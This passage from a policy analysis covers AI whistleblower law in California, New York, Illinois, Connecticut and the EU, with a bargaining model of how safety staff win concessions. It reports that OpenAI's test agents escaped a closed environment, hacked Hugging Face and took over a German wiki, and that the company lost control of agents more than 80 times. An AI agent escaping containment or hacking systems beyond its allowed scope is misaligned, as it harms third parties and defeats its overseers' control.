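The change of majority may matter more for pre-emption. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, and was prepared to go ahead without Obernolte. If the new version again left out whistleblowers, California would have a strong argument that SB 53's employee protections were more stringent than the federal law and therefore not displaced.

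## What the authorities that receive reports can do

Until Congress acts, a safety researcher in California who takes a warning outside her company will usually send it to a state official. The official must then judge whether she is right, get evidence from the company and find legal grounds to intervene. Her report will not worry her managers much if they expect the official to fail at any of these steps.

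### California's Attorney General

Only the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. Under the Act (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

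This list does not include releasing a dangerous model, and the Act gives nobody the power to stop such a release. The company in the filter example could owe $2 million for cutting short its outside tests and for claiming to have followed its framework, but it would owe nothing for the danger itself. The Institute for Law & AI concluded in early 2026 that the Attorney General had "no clear mandate to intervene" when a danger did not involve breaking the law.

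In November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead, suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unfair" practices as well as unlawful ones, so a company can violate it without breaking any rule written for AI.

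If the courts accept this argument, the gap that the Institute for Law & AI identified will shrink. The argument might also help employees whom SB 53 leaves out. If releasing an unsafe model can be an unfair business practice, the product engineer in the filter example could argue that he was reporting a violation even if he said only that the filter seemed unsafe.

The suit asks for $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which would come to about $200,000 if each case counted as one violation. California courts have often counted consumer-law violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered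 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order forbidding certain tests without safeguards would be the closest thing California has to the nuclear regulator's power to keep a plant shut. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found.

Bonta can also demand evidence before he sues. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and asked anyone with information to contact his office, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The figure of more than 80 incidents was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state's questions therefore produced new information. But Bonta's office said OpenAI had still not answered "detailed questions" when he sued, according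 to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An employee could be very useful to investigators in such a case by telling them what to ask for.

Bonta's office also needs people who can understand the answers, because a lawyer cannot easily tell whether two successful attempts to get past a biological filter are alarming or routine. Bonta told Reuters that he was building expertise in AI oversight in his office, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

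The Attorney General can pass a researcher's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, he must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. This list doesn't include the employee's identity, although the Act expressly protects it in the Attorney General's annual report.

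That annual report is due from 1 January 2027. It must give the Legislature and the Governor anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed. The Act does not require him to say what he did about them. If he includes that anyway, employees will have their first real evidence about q, the chance that the authority acts. Many reports but no investigations would probably discourage employees from reporting.

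### Leverage from a corporate restructuring

The Attorney General has had much more power over OpenAI than SB 53 gives him, because OpenAI began as a charity. In April 2025 ten former employees asked him and his Delaware counterpart to stop the company from moving control of its technology to a for-profit business, as reported in Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. The two officials later wrote to OpenAI's board that its plan was "subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*

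Bonta eventually cleared the restructuring. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report. In the model, L was very large, because the officials could have blocked a deal worth far more to OpenAI than a safety committee would cost. The former employees may have had little influence on the outcome, since labour leaders and nonprofits had also petitioned the officials in the same month. Few other AI companies will need this kind of permission.

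### The Office of Emergency Services and the federal agencies

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) may know more about AI companies than the Attorney General does. It must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents and may review reports from the public. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. From January 2027, it must publish its own anonymised annual report on incidents.

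OES cannot fine anyone, and the Institute for Law & AI finds that it lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour. It can pass incident reports to other officials. If the researcher tells the Attorney General about an incident and OES has no record of it, the company may have broken the reporting rule. Her report is then easier to act on, because it is easier to prove that a record is missing than that a model is dangerous.

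SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports to a "federal authority", but in early 2026 the Institute for Law & AI found none with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission has since come closest. One of its officials confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI labs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The commission can demand documents and seek orders against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

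### New York

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can report through a secure portal that keeps their complaints confidential, according to Mondaq.

James invited reports of danger, but the laws she cited mostly require a violation. New York's SHIELD Act requires reasonable data security, and a federal computer crime law allows civil claims over hacking. Another state law, the FAIR Business Practices Act, extends consumer protection to unfair and abusive practices, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). James might use that act for a suit like Bonta's.

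From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so safety staff in New York will rely on the state's general law. That law protects people who report serious public danger and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, covers contractors. The contracted tester in the filter example would therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

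The RAISE Act also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can issue rules and set standards for the safety of frontier models, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm. This power may matter more than the penalties. For example, the department could set a minimum period of outside testing, a definite limit like the 250 hours at the Millstone nuclear plant. A researcher could then report that her company had fallen short of it, whatever the company's own framework promised.

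In November, New York Attorney General James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. It appears to be the first state team devoted only to AI, and she was still hiring lawyers for it late that month, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit will also lend technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), though it will first need engineers or outside experts to provide that expertise.

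### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but large developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework until 1 January 2028. An employee who reports a broken promise in 2027 may therefore not be reporting a breach of that duty. The Act bars retaliation against covered employees who report a violation or a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic AI risk, and it requires large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels.

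Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, large developers must also hire independent auditors with expertise in frontier model safety each year and send the state a redacted report. Audits could raise q, because an official who receives a tip about skipped tests can check it against an expert's findings.

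The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only he can enforce the Act, so an employee the company punishes probably cannot sue under it. She would have to persuade him to take up her case or rely on the state's older whistleblower law.

One clause resembles a licence because, from January 2027, it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

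The Legal 500 also lists Connecticut among the states that have recently passed AI laws. The state's general employment statutes already give safety staff unusual protections. Section 31-51m protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a public body. Section 31-51q applies free-speech rights to private workplaces, so an employer may be liable for punishing an employee who speaks about a matter of public concern, unless the speech substantially interferes with her work or her working relationships. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the state's Supreme Court extended this protection to some things employees say as part of their jobs, including warnings about threats to health and safety.

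Connecticut's Section 31-51q could protect a researcher who talks to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues proposed that the federal bill protect public reports and called such protection unprecedented in the United States, but Section 31-51q is a partial precedent. A company would argue, however, that revealing confidential test results destroys a working relationship. Also, few of the people who test the most capable models work in Connecticut.

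### The European Union

The EU has the strongest authority discussed here. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public safety. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

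This duty largely removes the problem of dangers that are legal. If a company knows that its model can help someone build a biological weapon and does little about it, the company has probably already broken the law, so a researcher can report the danger as a violation.

The European Commission's AI Office oversees these models and gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to run the tests. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office employs technical specialists, and a scientific panel can alert it to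 risks.

In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel that accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, former staff, contractors and people who work for suppliers. Authorities must generally keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, except in some investigations and court cases.

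A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel if her company's model is on the EU market, and the AI Office can act on what she sends. But the directive probably would not protect her from dismissal, because it works through the national laws of EU countries, and California law will normally govern a dismissal in San Francisco. California's Section 1102.5 covers reports of breaches of federal, state and local law, but not of the AI Act. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers reports to American officials and lawyers, but not to European ones. If the same facts also show a breach of SB 53, she would be safer reporting them to California's Attorney General, though a court might not protect her for sending a copy to Brussels.

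A colleague in the company's Dublin office is in a much better position, because Irish law protects him if he reports and the AI Office can use his evidence about a model built in California. But he can only report a problem he knows about, and managers decide which offices see the test results.

### Which authority could win a costly concession

| Authority | How it gets evidence | Largest penalty | Can it stop a model? | Technical staff | Reporter's identity |
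|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Subpoenas | $1m per violation of SB 53; $2,500 per violation of consumer law, plus profits | Only through a court | Building expertise | Exempt from public-records requests; confidential in the hotline's initial review |
| California OES | Company incident reports and risk summaries | None | No | Needs AI specialists | No duty of confidentiality to whistleblowers |
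| New York Attorney General (RAISE Act from January 2027) | Subpoenas, incident reports | $1m, then $3m per violation | Only through a court | New unit, still hiring in November 2026 | Confidential portal |
| Illinois Attorney General (from January 2027) | Incident reports; outside audits from 2028 | $1m, then $3m per violation | No direct power | Can draw on auditors' findings | Anonymous channel inside the company |
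| EU AI Office (enforcement from August 2026) | Document demands, tests of the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU | In-house specialists and a scientific panel | Encrypted channel; anonymous reports allowed |

With the worked example's odds for a protected researcher (p = 0.5 and q = 0.1), each dollar the authority could take from the company counts as five cents in the managers' decision. A penalty must therefore reach $100 million to make the $5 million delay worth accepting, and $600 million for the $30 million delay.

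A $3 million penalty in New York or Illinois has an expected cost of $150,000 if the chance of it being imposed is 5%. California would have to find 600 separate violations of SB 53 to reach $600 million. A company may publish a missing document to avoid these fines, but it will not delay a launch over them when a rival is about to release its own model.

The EU's maximum fine could make the company accept the $30 million delay. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.2 billion, an expected cost of $60 million. A fine of half that size would have an expected cost equal to that of the delay. However, this assumes that p is 0.5, and an American researcher has much less protection when she reports to Brussels. If p falls to 0.05, its value without protection in the original example, the expected cost is $6 million and the company again refuses the delay. American safety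 staff therefore have less protection when they report to the EU, which can do the most to their employers, than when they report to authorities that can do little.

A company can also respond by delaying the launch only in Europe. If Europe accounts for a fifth of the cost of delay, waiting two weeks there costs $6 million rather than $30 million. The researcher gets her extra tests before Europeans can use the model, but Americans get it on the original date.

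A court order could give an American authority similar force. Suppose an injunction would cost the company $1 billion by delaying its main model. With p at 0.5, the managers would accept the $30 million delay if they thought the chance of such an order was above 6 per cent. Florida's Attorney General has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If Florida or California wins such an order, managers elsewhere will have reason to raise their estimates of that chance.

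### What a weak authority can still do

These calculations may understate what a state official can do without winning a case. An official can subpoena the company, which takes up engineers' and lawyers' time, or pass a report to legislators, who can hold a hearing. Investors may want to know why the state is asking questions, especially if the company is about to sell shares. Bonta announced his investigation of OpenAI more than two months before he sued, so the bad publicity could start before the lawsuit.

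To include this in the model, let g be the chance that a report leads to a public inquiry and I the cost of dealing with that inquiry. Publicity now arrives with the inquiry, so the expected cost of refusing the researcher is

p[g(I + M) + qL].

OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour gives some idea of how large the cost of an inquiry, I, can be. The review tied up about 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day and could last for months, according to Infobae. Sixty days at that rate would cost $30 million. If g is 0.4 and M is still $20 million, refusing the researcher costs the company about $10 million, almost all of it from the inquiry and the publicity. That is the same as when every report led to publicity, and it is enough for the researcher to win the $5 million delay. For the researcher to win the $30 million delay, the inquiry and the publicity together would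 have to cost about $150 million.

Investors' reaction could make up the difference. A 0.03 per cent fall in the value of a $500 billion company is $150 million. But investors may dislike a late launch even more than an inquiry, and their reaction would then raise K as well.

OpenAI's review is also an unusually expensive case. It followed an attack on another company, and OpenAI had announced the attack itself. An official who receives one employee's warning about a future danger would probably ask for much less. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general responded to the same attack with a letter telling Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" (quoted in City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). The value of g could be far below 0.4 for a warning that comes before any harm.

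State officials do not seem to think their powers are enough. According to Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, the attorneys general of 23 states, including California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, told Congress in a September letter that they were using existing state laws against AI labs but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters".

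A company that has received a subpoena cannot get it withdrawn by agreeing to two more weeks of tests. A company already under investigation may therefore have less to fear from another report, unless the report contains evidence that the investigators lack. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the state's complaint against OpenAI over its chatbot alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from internal and external experts. A written warning that managers ignored can become evidence of this kind, so they have some reason to take the next one seriously even during an investigation.

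## How safety staff and companies behaved in 2026

No AI company employee appears to have brought a public claim under SB 53 in the Act's first year. The closest case is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, filed in a California court in June 2026. But xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, before the Act took effect, so he has to rely on older law.

Many safety staff openly criticised their companies in 2026, and the companies made some concessions. But staff mostly spoke on social media, in a petition or to outside researchers, and SB 53 does not protect criticism made in any of these ways.

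### Which companies count

No official list of large frontier developers appears to be public, though the Institute for Law & AI counts OpenAI as one. xAI very probably qualifies too, since it is now a subsidiary of SpaceX and the Act counts affiliates' revenue. Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million a year, so whether they qualify depends only on how much computing power they have used to train a model. Anthropic expected the Act to cover it.

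### What the companies' policies promise

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Because it followed the row over the company's exit agreements, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the question of how much of it was public relations. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced it with a 13-page version. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, calls the new version the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. The Initiative had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy.

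OpenAI's new policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category and gives examples such as gaps in red-teaming. A compliance team coordinates all reports. Subject experts and senior leaders review those about safety, which may also go to a board committee. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not promise several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice, and SB 53 binds it either way, but an employee who knows only the policy will expect less protection than the law gives her. The policy also leaves OpenAI free to claim attorney-client privilege over its discussions of her report, which could keep useful evidence out of a later lawsuit.

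The policy seems more generous than the Act in that it does not limit the anonymous channel to covered employees. So the product engineer in the filter example could apparently use the channel at OpenAI.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, at the time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern him. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), outside research partners and evaluators seem able to use the channel. If so, the contracted tester in the filter example could report through it, but SB 53 would not protect her for doing so.

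| | Published by January 2026 | Who handles a safety report | People outside the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance team, experts, senior leaders, possibly a board committee | The 2024 version covered contractors |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The executive in charge of that policy, or the president | Seems to include research partners and evaluators |
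| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; internal policies unpublished | Not public | Not public |
| Meta | Nothing, or fragments | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | Nothing, or fragments | Not public | Not public |

Google and xAI have another reason to be more open. Both signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) reports that the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include making the whistleblowing policy readily available to workers, for instance by publishing it. A company could do this by putting the policy on an internal website, but outsiders then could not check its contents.

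In May 2024, OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced such terms in its severance agreements.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight zero for measuring outcomes such as retaliation, for training staff and for independent certification. Some of the zeros were probably due to companies not publishing their policies, since a grader cannot give marks for a policy it cannot see. A month later, Anthropic committed to monitoring and reviewing its whistleblowing system.

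SB 53 almost certainly shaped some of OpenAI's new policy, which appeared in the month the Act took effect and links to the Attorney General's whistleblower page. The Act may also have influenced Anthropic. AIWI described Anthropic as the first company to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but it did so two weeks before SB 53 was due to take effect.

There are other explanations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun its revision before receiving the critique. AIWI had also been campaigning since July 2025 for companies to publish their policies, with the support of more than 35 signatories. The Information reported that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Improving a policy also requires little sacrifice from a company, and even the weak-authority version of the bargaining model predicts concessions of that kind.

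### Two disputed dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing but concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation.

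She had raised her concerns inside the company. SB 53 protects internal reports, but harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. She would have a better claim under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed the launch would break a law. OpenAI might then have to prove, under the contributing-factor standard, that it would have dismissed her for the alleged discrimination alone. Sayidali and colleagues describe no concession by the company.

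Kim gives a similar account of xAI. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's own supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, refused to put it in place. He says Ba dismissed him just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no court has tested the claims.

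Kim's lawyers had to present his warnings about danger as warnings about illegal conduct. The complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI can reply that Kim was predicting violations rather than reporting any. If SB 53 had been in force and his job had made him a covered employee, he might have argued instead that he was reporting a catastrophic danger.

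He filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned initial public offering. Bad publicity is especially damaging just before an offering, so the timing may have improved his chances of a settlement. But it could not help him win the safety measures he says he wanted, because he had left the company nine months earlier.

### A petition and a resignation

During the summer OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and other cases emerged of AI agents exceeding their limits while companies tested them. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to slow development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up.

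Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who coined the term "pacing", later counted 1,386 signatories including herself. As quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading companies, which would imply a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. Only 13 current and former employees had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years before. A company can dismiss one signatory fairly easily, but dismissing a tenth of its staff would badly disrupt its work. The number of signatures therefore lowered r, the chance of retaliation, for each signatory.

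The law did much less for the signatories. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect reports made to officials or inside the company, not public petitions. Even if a signatory had sent the petition to a federal agency, a general request to slow the industry down would probably not count as a report of a specific danger from her employer.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

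Neither man was making a protected disclosure. Coxon had already quit, and Anthropic had stopped using the kind of agreement that OpenAI once used to silence departing staff. Hubinger had more to lose and depended on his employer's tolerance. He may have thought that risk was small, since within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, himself called for slower progress.

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Its title uses the petition's language, so the staff had at least influenced how he described the problem. Anthropic also said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This was a real concession, because an evaluator with access to a company can find things the company would rather keep private. A chief executive concedes much less by calling for an industry-wide slowdown,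 since his own company need not slow down until its rivals agree.

It is unclear how much of this Coxon and the petitioners caused. The strongest rival explanation is the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before the letter and, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), contributed to Coxon's resignation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI in the week of Coxon's posts, but they asked about the company's agents. California also enacted a law on independent AI auditors that week, but the legislature must have passed it before Governor Newsom could sign it.

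The Korea Times reports that a broader group of lawmakers, including some Republicans, reacted to Coxon than to earlier warnings by AI staff. A resignation may have had more effect after the attack because the public had just seen an example of what safety staff feared.

Coxon's case also fits the bargaining model poorly. A threat to speak gives employees leverage only until they carry it out, and Coxon had already spoken and left. If his resignation influenced Anthropic, it probably did so by making managers expect more departures or more public criticism from people like Hubinger.

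### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact when METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had given the two organisations access for six days.

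OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak said the company blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top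 executives, as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a real rule about sensitive information and enforce it more strictly against people who annoy it. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI knew of no law that would cover the researchers' alleged disclosures to a private organisation, and thought there probably should not be one. By Balesni's and Korbak's own account, the reason OpenAI gave them was therefore conduct the law does not protect. They might have a claim if they could show that internal warnings about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law also played a part.

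This leaves a gap in the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September. An outside evaluator will learn more if safety staff can tell it where to look, but METR is a private organisation, and telling it something is not a protected disclosure even when the company has invited it in. Staff are protected only by the company's own rules on what they may share, and the three researchers said those rules had become unclear. In 2024, the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for an anonymous channel to an independent expert organisation, which would have helped.

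The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor how its models reason, and let its safety staff keep talking openly with outside researchers. A research leader at OpenAI replied in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The memo is weak evidence of a concession. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have lost little by agreeing, whether or not it meant to change anything. It also had other reasons to sound conciliatory, since California's Attorney General had subpoenaed it the week before and Representative Greg Casar had accused it of what looked like "firing whistleblowers". A written rule on which outside organisations staff may talk to, and about what, would be stronger evidence, and the researchers' letter asked for one.

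Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that they could be next. For any of her former colleagues who agree, r has risen, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely correct.

### Incidents that came out by other routes

The Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI is a rough check on whether staff had been reporting incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. Some employees must have known about the undisclosed incidents, at least once the company had identified them.

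Outsiders brought the best-known incidents to light. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July attack. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, and OpenAI had reportedly known about the takeover for months. An employee may have helped the state's investigators get the figure of 80, but no public evidence suggests this.

If staff stayed silent, they may have had reasons other than fear. Many of the incidents may have been minor, and an agent that gets onto somebody else's server does not normally threaten 50 lives. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published framework, the breach violated SB 53, and any OpenAI employee in California could have reported it under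 section 1102.5.

The complaint quotes public warnings by current and former OpenAI employees about the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state uses these warnings to argue that the danger is real and urgent, so unprotected speech can help a receiving authority to act. In the model, publicity (M) may have raised q, the chance that the authority acts, as it probably did at Millstone.

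### Why successful pressure is hard to see

The public hears mainly about disputes in which bargaining failed, so a list of the year's episodes will make whistleblower protection look weaker than it is. If a researcher gets the two extra weeks of testing she asked for, she has no reason to call a reporter, and her managers have no reason to announce that they nearly refused.

The number of reports can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose safety staff ask for a delay 100 times. The delay would cost the company $5 million in 90 cases and $30 million in the other ten. If the authority is weak and publicity is full, as in the worked example, an unprotected researcher threatens the company with an expected loss of about $1 million. The managers therefore refuse all 100 requests. One researcher in twenty then reports, which makes five reports.

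Protection raises the expected loss to about $10 million. The managers now grant the 90 cheaper delays and refuse the other ten. Half of the researchers they refuse report, so there are again five reports. An outsider would see no change, although the managers had changed their decision in 90 per cent of the disputes.

The lack of public SB 53 claims is consistent with this story, but also with nobody using the law. Delay also explains some of it. Kim sued about nine months after his dismissal, and after the same delay, an employee dismissed in October 2026 would not sue until the middle of 2027.

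Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many internal reports they receive, how many are anonymous, what they change as a result and how often the people who report face retaliation. Anthropic has informally given METR some information on the use of its reporting system, according to AIWI, but has not committed to publishing regular figures.

### What employees know about their channels

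There is little evidence on whether staff know about and trust these channels. AIWI says many employees do not learn that their company has a whistleblowing system until it is too late, but it gives no figure. The survey result that Ganz and Koch cite concerns trust in the government, not in companies' own channels.

AIWI's figures from finance suggest why an informed employee might avoid reporting internally. In 2021, 75 per cent of whistleblowers in successful SEC cases had first reported inside their company. In the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, 95 per cent had done so.

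If both figures applied to the same 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom suffered retaliation, then 19 of the 75 who reported internally would have suffered it, or about one in four, compared with one of the 25 who went straight to the SEC. Retaliation would then be about six times as common among those who reported internally. The two figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. But internal reporting is plausibly riskier, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers.

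Staff who follow that advice lose leverage, because their managers get no chance to concede. An internal channel that employees trust therefore benefits both sides. OpenAI took a step towards one when it gave its compliance team the central role, but AIWI still finds it unclear how independent that team is from the company's lawyers and executives.

### Does protection backfire?

Some companies might respond to whistleblower laws by telling safety staff less, sending every discussion of risk through lawyers, or treating the people who test models as likely informers. Although Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, The Information reports that it, OpenAI and some of their competitors have lobbied against laws that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might leak. A company that fears this has a reason to share fewer secrets with the staff the law protects.

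A little secrecy could cancel the effect of protection. In the earlier illustration, five safety employees each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting a skipped test, so the chance of at least one report was 41 per cent. If a new law doubles each person's chance to 20 per cent, but the company responds by telling only two of them about the test, the chance of a report falls to 36 per cent. The other three also know less about the model they are supposed to make safe.

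SB 53 may make this easier. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article for company lawyers, advises them to identify covered employees, send those employees the required notices and review the company's insurance against employment claims. The notices help employees, but by identifying who is covered, managers also learn which of their staff have special rights to report a danger.

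Advocates of protected channels reply that staff naturally try to solve problems at work first, and that disputes become public when this fails. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argues that a company with a reliable internal system learns of problems before they become crises. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits, which is consistent with this argument but is only a correlation.

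The events of 2026 do not strongly support either side. In October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over their handling of information, which left their colleagues unsure what they could say. This is weak evidence that SB 53 backfired. The alleged disclosures went to a private organisation, and the Act does not protect such disclosures, so fear of the Act is a poor explanation for the dismissals. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking in 2024, before the Act existed. Its concern about leaks seems to have other causes, such as competition and theft.

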